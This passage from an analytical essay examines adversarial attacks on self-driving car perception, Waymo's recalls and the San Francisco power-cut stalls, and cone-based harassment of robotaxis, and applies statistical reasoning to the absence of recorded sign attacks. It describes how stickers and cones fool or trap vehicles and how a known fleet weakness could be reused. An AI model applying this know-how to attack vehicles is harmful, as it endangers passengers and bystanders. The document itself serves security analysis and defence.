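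This suggests that the tests on the car park roof, at 5 mph, were unusually hard for the attacker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. Suppose a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, independently of the other seconds. It then has a 10% chance of hiding the sign for 22 seconds and a 66% chance of hiding it for four. An attack also counted as a failure in the rooftop tests if the car displayed the stop sign only at the last moment. At 30 mph, a car that first detects the sign from five metres away cannot stop for it. Some of the 28 harmless combinations might therefore be dangerous at normal speeds, although nobody has tested this on these cars.

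The simulation has biases in both directions. It may overstate violations because the simulated car lacked a map, a driver and long-term memory for signs, any of which could have prevented some violations. It may also understate them because the researchers dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses tend to come in long runs, since consecutive frames look alike, and a long run of misses makes a car lose track of a sign.

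In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They altered the image of the car ahead in recorded videos and measured OpenPilot's error in estimating its distance. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres and the strongest attack caused an error of 34 metres. An error that large could greatly affect braking, but the researchers measured only the software's output, not how a car responded to it.

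They also tested a separate detector on stop signs, where the attacks had almost no advantage over random noise. The detector found 63% of the signs under random noise and 61% under the most effective attack. It found 89% under the attack that had caused the largest distance errors, though an attacker targeting stop signs would presumably choose a different method. So a comparison between natural errors and attacks can give different results for two tasks in the same paper.

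Even after an attack has fooled a car's camera, another safety system may prevent the accident. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that automatic emergency braking has the potential to prevent even sideways accidents, such as those in which a car leaves its lane. The paper says that emergency braking needs its own sensors, because if it shares the camera that the attacker has fooled, it may fail at the same moment. It adds that safety features can conflict, so adding one does not always make the car safer.

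### A mixed fleet and a fleet with one software stack

On the car park roof, no design fooled more than one model of car. This suggests that differences between brands give ordinary traffic some protection against hiding attacks, and that a fleet whose cars all run the same software lacks this protection.

Suppose an altered sign has a 1 in 15 chance of fooling any given software, independently of the others, and 1,000 cars pass it. If all the cars run the same software, the sign fools either all of them or none, and the average is about 67 cars. Dividing the cars equally among ten brands with different software leaves the average unchanged, but the sign then has about an even chance of fooling at least one brand and almost no chance of fooling all ten.

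Testing 30 designs in advance and using the best one helps an attacker against both fleets, but it helps far more against the fleet with a single software stack. There is an 87% chance that at least one design works against that stack, and it then fools all 1,000 cars. Against the mixed fleet, the best design will probably fool two or three of the ten brands, or 200 to 300 cars.

Real brands are not fully independent. Two carmakers may buy their sign recognition from the same supplier, and one brand may sell several versions. Both successes on the roof also involved the same car, which suggests some software is more vulnerable in general.

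Robotaxi fleets come closest to running a single software stack, but none of these experiments tested a robotaxi. Robotaxis have maps and lidar that could reveal a sign hidden by an attack. An attacker also can't buy a robotaxi and test stickers against it in private, as they could with a family car. Testing on passing robotaxis would be slower and would risk discovery, especially if the operator reviews unusual events.

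Brand differences probably give less protection against appearing attacks. The study that reached 97% does not report whether a single picture fooled both of its cars. But in its outdoor tests, a false stop sign designed on one detector fooled six others in 64% to 100% of frames. With sign memory, even the lowest of these rates would put a false sign on the display during almost every approach. In cars that only show an icon, drivers of many brands would get a wrong warning. A car that brakes by itself would need a map or another independent source to reject the sign.

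## Failures shared across a fleet without an attacker

One reason Goodfellow gave for worrying more about attacks than about ordinary mistakes was that many models share the same errors. If only attackers could produce shared errors, a fleet that nobody was attacking would fail one car at a time. Waymo's robotaxis are a test of this because thousands of them run the same company's software, and American law requires the company to report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Waymo filed five relevant recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and in December 2025 many of its cars stalled on the same evening during a power cut.

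A robotaxi recall involves little more than a report and a software update. Waymo owns all the cars and installs the update itself, so nobody has to take a car to a garage.

### Five defects in one fleet

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped correctly, but some then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. One moves the car out of the way if it is holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. The other predicts what other road users will do. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it makes those predictions, and the software then sometimes treated the car as holding up the bus it had stopped for. The cars had detected the bus correctly, so the error was in prediction and planning.

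Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

The recall for flooded roads also concerns a planning error. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report.

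At least some of the errors at freeway roadworks were in perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six, in Phoenix, cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes those seven to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, to a failure to recognize the construction zone, or to both.

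Closed lanes caused more trouble in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. On the day it issued the recall over closed lanes, Waymo issued another after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions before the officer was briefly obstructed. The car may have lost sight of the officer or failed to keep following an instruction it had already received.

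| Recall | Cars covered | Events | Where the error arose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | At least 19 in Austin | Prediction and planning | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 described | Planning | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Perception, planning or both | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
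| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Perception, planning or both | No freeway driving; final fix pending |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision described | Unclear | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The figure of 4,488 comes from Rivers, who cites the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, but that number probably came from the June filing, which has the same figure.

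A recall includes cars that have the defect but have not failed. In its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%, because every one had the affected system. The 13 construction-zone events amount to about one for every 300 recalled cars, but an error rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly.

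Only the roadworks failures clearly include perception errors. A perfect camera would not have prevented the failures involving school buses or the flood. A better detector is also of limited use against an attacker, who doesn't need to fool the camera if the car already responds wrongly to a scene it has perceived correctly.

### Weakness, trigger and timing

Cars share a weakness if they would all make the same mistake in the same situation. They share a trigger if a single event or object, such as a storm or a row of cones, puts several of them in that situation. They may then fail at the same moment or days apart. People often call all of these cases "correlated failure", but their consequences differ a great deal.

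In the school-bus failures, the cars shared a weakness, but each bus was a separate trigger, and the citations were spread over seven weeks. Harm of this sort mostly adds up car by car, and an average-rate model works for it as long as the analyst notices when a new release changes the rate.

The 13 roadworks failures, by contrast, fell on only three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If 13 events had fallen on random days in that period, the chance of seven or more on a single day would have been about one in two million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the time, which left fewer days for events to fall on, but chance is still a poor explanation. More likely, several cars met the same closure, or closures laid out in the same way.

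A row of cones that the cars misinterpret therefore acts much like an adversarial sticker, affecting one car after another until somebody intervenes. Nobody chose the site for its danger, but people work in closed lanes, so the assumption that natural errors mostly happen when nothing is in the way does not hold for this error. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, the department's spokesperson told Rivers that the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

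Still, a closure affects only the cars that drive up to it. For many cars to fail at once across a city, they have to depend on something that fails everywhere.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

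Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending employees far more requests than usual, and the employees took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

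Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is almost certainly a count of stops. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The two accounts agree better on how the stops ended. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, which leaves at most 63 where it did not, and SFCTA reports at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve.

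The 1,593 stops are an upper limit on the effect of the dark signals. Waymo points out that they include stops for other reasons, such as congestion and erratic human drivers. It gives no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so the number of extra stops is unknown.

None of this was a perception error in the usual sense. The lights were off, and Waymo says its cars recognized this in the vast majority of cases. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems broadly right, although the rule that a car waits for an answer is also part of the software. Smith objects to that rule in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, saying that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably does not belong in the class of vehicles that can manage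 without a human.

Cars that had been operating acceptably could start to fail together when they request remote help faster than employees can answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employees can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, no car waits long. At twelve, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next to ask will wait twelve minutes. A 50% rise in requests has turned a minor delay into a traffic jam, with no change in any car's software. Cars stuck in the jam may then send further requests.

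The same threshold explains why smaller power cuts were a poor guide to the risk of a mass stall. Waymo says its confirmation rule had worked well in them, and it probably had, because they never filled the queue. Anyone who estimated the risk from those power cuts would have put it far too low. An average-rate model can fail in this way even without an attacker.

The power cut met all the conditions for a shared failure. The cars had a common weakness because they depended on the same group of employees. The dark traffic signals were a common trigger, and the backlog made the failures happen at the same time.

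According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. As a rough calculation, if all 1,593 stops had happened within three hours and lasted ten minutes each, about 90 cars would have been standing still at any one time.

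In Vivek and colleagues' simulation of Manhattan, 90 stopped cars would have left nearly every street open. San Francisco is a different city, but the contrast with what happened there is large enough to need an explanation. The formula behind the simulation places stopped cars at random along a road. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, where one car can obstruct two streets, and the traffic around them was already jammed. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis could not move until others got out of their way. A simulation that places stopped cars at random may therefore understate the harm from cars that all stop for the same reason, because that reason also determines where they stop.

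One of the two fires was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, so the same event stopped the cars and created the need for clear streets. A disaster can thus cause a failure at the moment when it does the most harm, though such timing is usually associated with attackers. Axios makes the same point about earthquakes and floods, in which hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers.

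### What an attacker could do with a known weakness

Natural errors and attacks can both cause correlated failures, but attackers can also repeat the trigger. Waymo listed 13 construction-zone events for five weeks, in a fleet of 3,871 cars. That number may be small because confusing closures are rare, not because the cars usually cope with them. Suppose one arrangement of cones misleads half the robotaxis that meet it. Someone who copied it where 50 robotaxis pass in a night would cause 25 events that night, nearly twice the number Waymo listed for the five weeks.

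How useful this is to an attacker depends on the weakness. Exploiting the school-bus defect requires a school bus, and exploiting the flood defect requires a flood. Cones are cheap, but a car led into an empty lane by fake cones has no workers to hit. The workers are at real closures, which the cars may enter without an attacker's help. Manual traffic control looks easier to abuse. InsideEVs' *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises the question of what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. Many human drivers would presumably also obey a confident stranger in a reflective vest, so robotaxis are not the only vehicles at risk.

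To reproduce the evening of 20 December, an attacker would have to black out a large part of a city or flood the remote employees with requests in some other way. Causing a blackout is a major crime with far worse effects than stalled taxis. Flooding the employees with requests may have become harder, because Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there request confirmation less often. This shortens the queue, but it adds another input that all the cars in the region share, so an error in it would affect all of them.

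Recall reports are public, so a potential attacker can learn from them which scenes cause trouble. The danger depends on what Waymo has done by the time a report appears. It filed the school-bus report on 10 December 2025, more than three weeks after the last car had received the update. The flood report appeared while the permanent fix was still in development, but Waymo had already restricted driving on roads that might flood. Waymo filed the first version of the construction-zone report on 17 June 2026, twelve days before the update reached the last car, but it had restricted freeway driving since 19 May. When the report on closed lanes came out in November, Waymo had just stopped using freeways altogether.

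In each case, Waymo had changed the software or withdrawn the cars before it published. Secrecy would not have achieved much anyway. Koopman notes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that prominent news stories preceded the recalls for school buses, floods and construction zones. An attacker could have learned about those weaknesses from the news.

The reports also leave out much of what an attacker would want. The construction-zone report says that cars may enter the zones "under certain circumstances", but it doesn't give the cone spacing or the traffic conditions. An attacker would have to work these out by experimenting on passing robotaxis.

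### Fleet-wide updates as a remedy

One update can repair a shared fault in every car, but Waymo's school-bus fault stayed active for eight weeks after the first known event on 22 September 2025. Waymo's safety committee decided on the update on 30 October, and every car had it 18 days later, so more than half of the eight weeks went on noticing and diagnosing the fault.

Withdrawing the cars is much faster. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the event, and in San Francisco it suspended its service within an hour or so of the backlog. Withdrawal is probably the best defence against an attacker who has found a new weakness, but a few incidents can then take the fleet off a type of road. Withdrawal also still depends on somebody recognizing the pattern. Koopman complains that Waymo took no apparent action after the first construction-zone event on 11 April. Five more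 cars drove into roadworks eight days later, and the committee's reviews began the day after that.

Updates can also spread faults. The school-bus defect came from a routine release that Waymo installed across the fleet in mid-September. The feature for getting out of a bus's way already existed but had not caused this behaviour until the release changed the predictions it relied on. Installing releases in stages limits the number of cars exposed to a new fault, but it also delays repairs. Waymo accepted some delay even for its urgent school-bus fix, which it rolled out over twelve days.

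The fixes have a mixed record. Austin school officials counted at least five more incidents after the school-bus update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the last car received the update.

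A majority of incidents after the update is compatible with a large improvement. The period before the update lasted about eight weeks and the period after it about fifty, so an equal split would have meant that weekly incidents fell to about a sixth, even as the fleet grew. But either the original weakness survived in some form or the cars had another one with the same result, and anybody who read the December report could have known where to look for it.

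Koopman lists three quick fixes, for school buses, floods and construction zones, that were followed by further incidents. A fourth came that autumn. On 6 November 2026, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed with cones for construction. The wording suggests that the update mainly kept cars away from closures rather than teaching them to recognize cones, in which case it could not help a car that met a closure anyway. The three cars encountered this weakness in ordinary driving, and someone deliberately looking for one would have had a good chance of finding it too.

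## Recorded interference and what its scarcity shows

News stories and recall reports have described several weaknesses in Waymo's cars, so anyone who wanted to exploit one has had the chance. People have deliberately interfered with robotaxis, but in two well-documented campaigns they used traffic cones, and nothing suggests that the cars misread a sign, a signal or a lane marking.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

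Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026 and had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars by late November. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that the police suspect one man. He stopped in front of a Waymo car and placed orange cones from his boot around it "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). He then threw eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat, and drove off.

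The cones trapped the cars because the cars recognized them. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that Waymo's software treats cones as marking an area the car must not enter, so a car surrounded by cones has nowhere to go. The cones were real and only falsely suggested that somebody had closed the road, so a detector that stickers could not fool would still have left the car stuck.

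Nobody has established the man's motive. The Corolla's registration leads to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Tangermann suspects he has a grudge against driverless taxis, which is plausible but unproven.

Waymo counted at least 30 attacks, but its investigator reported only seven to the police. Tangermann writes that seven took place in October alone, but that is probably the number in the police report, which was filed in October. Prosecutors had filed no charges by late November. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed", a spokesperson told the Denver Post. Waymo disagrees, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

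A search of criminal court records would therefore find nothing of this campaign, and relying on the police would turn up less than a quarter of it. Stickers on signs may be recorded even less often, because they leave no mark on the car, while these attacks left egg all over a car in view of its own cameras.

### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

The earlier campaign was a protest by a group called Safe Street Rebel. In July 2023 the group posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi, which then stays where it is until somebody removes the cone (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of these incidents to the group over a few months.

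Mission Local (2023) followed four members on the night of 8 July, their fourth outing in a week. They met at about 9:30 p.m. with cones in their bicycle baskets and had reached their third and last car by 10:40. Driverless cars were already easy to find. Waymo had about 100 on the streets at any time, and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 300 at night, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

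The reason the method worked is less clear than in Denver, and neither company answered KQED's questions about it. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* reports that any fairly large object on the bonnet will work, and that the activists recommended cones because they are easy to get. If so, the car did not need to recognize the object as a cone. Tangermann thinks the cone blocks the cameras. On either account, stopping is the right response, and engineers could not safely remove that response, because the object on the bonnet might be a person.

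The protesters wanted attention. One said in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* that regulators should listen to the people affected. California was then deciding whether to let both companies carry passengers at all hours. Waymo called the protest "vandalism".

### Demonstrations, pranks, protest and harm

Other people have physically attacked the cars. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism after a bystander filmed him allegedly attacking a Waymo car in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Stumpf mentions other cars that people have burned, smashed, torn apart or rammed.

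| Kind | Case | Method | Did a vehicle misread the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Tencent's tests on a Tesla, 2019 | Crafted inputs for lane recognition | Yes, in the researchers' hands |
| Prank | Sign thefts in Florida, 1996 | Unbolting signs | No automated vehicle |
| Protest | San Francisco, 2023 | Cones on bonnets | No |
| Harassment of a company | Denver, 2026 | Cones and eggs | No |
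| Intended damage | East Hollywood, 2026 | Physical attack | No |

The table lists no case of a person making a car misread a sign in order to hurt somebody, but that does not show that none has happened. The calculations below assume that no such attack on a Waymo car is on record, and one confirmed case would disprove that assumption.

### What an incident database leaves out

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm in which an AI system played a part. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that it held more than 750 incidents by 2024. It is an obvious place to look for attacks on cars, though its rules exclude several kinds of relevant events.

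In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, reported that it could fool the lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot with crafted inputs and control the car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla questioned whether either attack was practical. The AI Incident Database still lists the demonstration as *Incident 159*, but its editors have downgraded it to an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The downgrade seems right, because counting researchers as attackers would make malicious attacks look more common than they are.

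The page also shows that an automatic classifier filed the demonstration under "lack of capability or robustness", although the same scheme has a category for malicious actors. A researcher who searched only the malicious actors category would miss the demonstration.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. The database normally excludes proof-of-concept attacks that cause no harm. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

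If somebody hides a stop sign with stickers and a robotaxi stops anyway because the sign is on its map, a built-in safeguard has worked. The database's editors would probably leave the event out, even if Waymo published every detail. The database therefore doesn't distinguish between an attack that good engineering defeated and no attack at all.

The database could count the Denver campaign's 30 attacks as one incident or as none. Atherton and McGregor allow a single entry for a campaign by the same people with the same tools and targets. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. People can throw eggs at ordinary taxis too, but a human driver could have got out and moved the cones.

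### Zero attacks in 270 million miles

Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week. If nobody on record has deliberately made one of them misread the road, how common could such attacks still be?

The standard answer is the rule of three. Assume that attacks happen independently of one another and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in M miles is then

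chance of none = e^(−λM)

A high rate makes a long silence unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would make it less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λM) equal to 0.05 gives λM = 3.0, so

upper bound = 3 / M = 3 / 270,000,000

The bound is about 1.1 attacks per 100 million miles, or 2.3 a year at the fleet's current annual mileage. It assumes that somebody would notice and record every attack. If only a tenth of attacks would be noticed and recorded, the 270 million miles count as 27 million, and the bound rises to 1.1 per 10 million miles, or 23 a year.

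The rule suits events such as punctures, which happen to cars independently of one another, but attacks don't happen that way. Suppose an analyst had applied the rule on 1 September 2026 to the method later used in Denver, ringing a Waymo car with cones and egging it, and had found no earlier case. The fleet had driven about 220 million miles by then, so the upper bound would have been 1.4 attacks per 100 million miles. That rate implies fewer than one attack in the following twelve weeks, but Waymo counted at least 30.

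The analyst's arithmetic would have been correct, but it wrongly assumed that the attacks were independent and occurred at a constant rate. The same man carried them out, and the rate jumped when Waymo arrived in a city where he objected strongly enough to attack its cars with eggs. The analyst could not have learned anything about him from the millions of miles driven earlier in Phoenix.

It makes more sense to assume that attackers turn up independently, and to apply the rule to them. With no attacks recorded in 270 million miles, the upper limit is then about three attackers. If each were as persistent as the man in Denver, they would carry out 90 attacks in total, or 33 per 100 million miles, which is thirty times the original bound.

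An attacker who persists is also easier to notice. If each attack has a one in ten chance of being discovered, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 will be. The lack of reported attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has been tampering with signs week after week where Waymo drives. It is much weaker evidence against a single attack, and no evidence against someone still testing stickers on a quiet road.

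### What a quiet year proves

The rule of three gives a limit but doesn't show how far silence should change anyone's mind. For that, one can compare two theories by how well each predicts the silence. Suppose that one person thinks there are 20 attacks a year and another thinks there is one. Each attack comes to light with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of a year with nothing on record is e^(−20d) on the first theory and e^(−d) on the second, so silence favours the lower rate by

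e^(−d) / e^(−20d) = e^(19d)

| Share of attacks detected | Chance of silence at 20 a year | Chance of silence at 1 a year | Odds in favour of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 37% | 95% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 14% | 90% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 78% | 116 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.005% | 61% | about 13,000 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the higher rate ten times as likely as the lower one would still favour it by nearly four to one after a year with no recorded interference, if 5% of cases were detected. If 50% were detected, they would have to abandon it. What the absence of records shows therefore depends mostly on the detection rate, d, which nobody has measured for altered signs.

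d probably depends on the harm. If a robotaxi runs a stop sign and hits somebody, the police, the company and the regulator all investigate, but perhaps nobody does if the junction was empty. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore much better evidence against attacks that injure people than against harmless ones, unless investigators mistake the cause for weather or ordinary vandalism.

The strongest figures in the table become weaker if attacks are clustered. Suppose that a persistent attacker turns up once a year on average and carries out 20 attacks. In 37% of years there would be no attacker, and so nothing to detect. With 50% detection, a year with no recorded attacks would then favour the lower rate by only 1.6 to 1, instead of 13,000 to 1. Several such years in a row would be stronger evidence, as long as motives and opportunities stayed the same.

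### Attacks that do not pay

Computer security has a similar puzzle. Most internet users ignore much of the advice they get, and yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this with the economics of large-scale crime. A criminal who attacks a crowd of strangers needs the whole operation to pay, and one easy victim is not enough. In simplified form,

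profit = (1 − b) × N × q × G − C

Here N is the number of people attacked, q is the share of attacks that succeed, G is the gain from each success, b is the chance that a bank or another service blocks the theft afterwards, and C is the cost of the whole operation. If someone uses their dog's name as a password, an attacker who knows the name can get in. Learning the names of a million strangers' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth, so people with this weak password mostly escape theft.

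The same calculation shows why a fraudster might leave road signs alone. Suppose the fraudster wants an automated car to miss a stop sign and hit an old car, to claim on the insurance. Suppose also that each attempt costs $300, a successful claim pays $5,000, and insurers reject half of all claims. If the sticker works one time in fifteen, about the rate in the car-park tests, an attempt brings in $167 on average and the fraudster loses money. If the fraudster has already tested the sticker and it always works, an attempt brings in $2,500 on average, but braking suddenly in front of an ordinary driver would still be simpler.

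Sticker attacks also lack the scale that makes spam profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from those that take separate effort for each one. Stickers are the second kind, because somebody has to put one on every sign. Such an attacker needs targets that are worth far more than average and has to be able to identify them. A thief would gain little from any junction, but someone who wants a fatal crash can easily see that a blind junction on a lorry route is a valuable target.

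Florêncio and Herley model only attackers who want money from strangers, leaving out those motivated by revenge, curiosity, emotion or the wish for fame. The San Francisco protesters had no interest in money, and the man in Denver does not seem to have made any. The economic argument therefore explains quite well why attackers seeking money are absent, but the people who do interfere with robotaxis seem to have other motives.

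It is normal for attacks to go unused. According to *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), the top 10% of software vulnerabilities account for 90% of the attacks across a million internet users. If attacks on cars are as concentrated, a newly published one will probably never be used.

### Five explanations for the silence

Plenty of people dislike robotaxis enough to damage them, but they seem to be angry at the cars and the companies, and making a car miss a stop sign would injure passengers or passers-by instead. That is a good reason to expect few such attacks from this group, though not a conclusive one, because a protester who says the cars are unsafe could make the point very effectively with a video of one running a stop sign.

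The explanation with the most direct support is that people have easier methods than stickers. Two campaigns had the motive and the time to disrupt robotaxis, and both used traffic cones. Researchers had published sticker designs years before, but a cone is cheap and works immediately. Anyone who wants to cause a crash rather than a stoppage can knock over a road sign. If this is why stickers are rare, their rarity is not evidence that interference in general is rare.

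Police learned of seven of the 30 attacks in Denver because Waymo reported them. Altered signs are probably harder to detect. A road crew that finds stickers on a stop sign will scrape them off as graffiti, and an owner whose car misses a sign will blame the software. Many harmless attacks could therefore go unnoticed, though it is less likely that many deaths would.

Recorded interference may be scarce because attackers have had few worthwhile targets so far. In many ordinary cars, a misread sign only changes an icon on the dashboard. Vehicles that drive themselves with nobody to correct them are still rare, and Waymo's November recall covered fewer than 4,500. At the present pace, Waymo's fleet will double its total mileage in about 16 months. If this explanation is right, the small number of past incidents is a poor guide to the next few years.

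People may have tried to interfere with vehicle perception and failed. Most of the published stickers that Wang and colleagues tested had no effect on ordinary cars, and a robotaxi also has a map. Someone who put one on a stop sign would probably have seen the car stop as usual, and might well have given up. Such an attempt would not appear in a police report or an incident database.

These explanations can all be true, but they have different implications for the future. A carmaker that thinks its defences explain the scarcity may feel free to leave them as they are. One that suspects attacks are going undetected should start inspecting signs. If technical attacks are rare because easier methods exist, engineers who stop the cone trick may lead a few determined people to try more technical attacks, although most would presumably switch to another easy method.

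### Predictions that silence cannot refute

A lack of recorded sticker attacks, however long it lasts, cannot refute the prediction that they will occur. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a prediction without a time limit can come true but can never be shown to be false, because the event may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. That record does not refute the claim that somebody will guess the password, and another fifteen years would not prove it secure.

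As a result, a newly discovered attack can justify a new defence, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. This matters when a defence makes perception worse in other ways. A carmaker that used adversarial training to guard against attackers who never came would lose accuracy in fog, and would never get evidence that it could safely stop using it.

Comparing a robotaxi fleet that has protection against stickers with one that doesn't may not help either, because both would have the same record until somebody attacked them. Herley gives the example of two ships, one with lifeboats and one without, whose passengers have the same experience unless their ship sinks. Even when attacks occur, they may be too rare to measure. Herley estimates that testing a defence against an attack that hits one internet user in a million each year would require watching millions of users for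 several years.

The value of a defence can be tested if its proponents say in advance when it should make a visible difference. The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't allow such a test, because nobody can show that it has been met. A prediction about signs that could turn out to be wrong might be that, within three years, operators with at least 500 robotaxis in a city will find one sign a year there that somebody altered to fool cars, provided that they investigate every case in which the camera misses a sign on the map.

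Herley is also less pessimistic than Brown and Cox about giving attacks a probability. Switching methods usually takes an attacker some resources, and Herley argues that probabilities are useful in practice once an analyst allows for realistic limits on attackers' money and knowledge. The choice of cones over stickers fits this view, but it doesn't give an attack rate, and on that point the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

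### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Little motive | Attacks stay aimed at the cars themselves | People share sticker designs for use against cars, or threaten operators with them |
| Easier methods | Sticker attempts begin once cones stop working | Cones stop working and nobody turns to stickers |
| Poor detection | Inspections find altered signs that nobody had reported | Operators notice most test signs, but find no real ones |
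| Few targets | Attempts rise with the number of driverless cars | Fleets grow several times over and attempts do not |
| Effective defences | Operators' logs contain altered signs that cars handled correctly | Known stickers fool robotaxis in tests |

Operators could already collect some of this evidence. When a sign is on Waymo's map but missing from the camera's output, the mismatch should leave a record. Misses caused by glare or snow would stop when the light changed or the snow melted, but a sticker would make many cars miss the same sign in all conditions, from the day it was applied until a crew cleaned the sign. Stored pictures could then show whether the sign had changed. If the stickers advertised a band, intent would remain uncertain, but a pattern that matched a published attack would be hard to explain as an accident.

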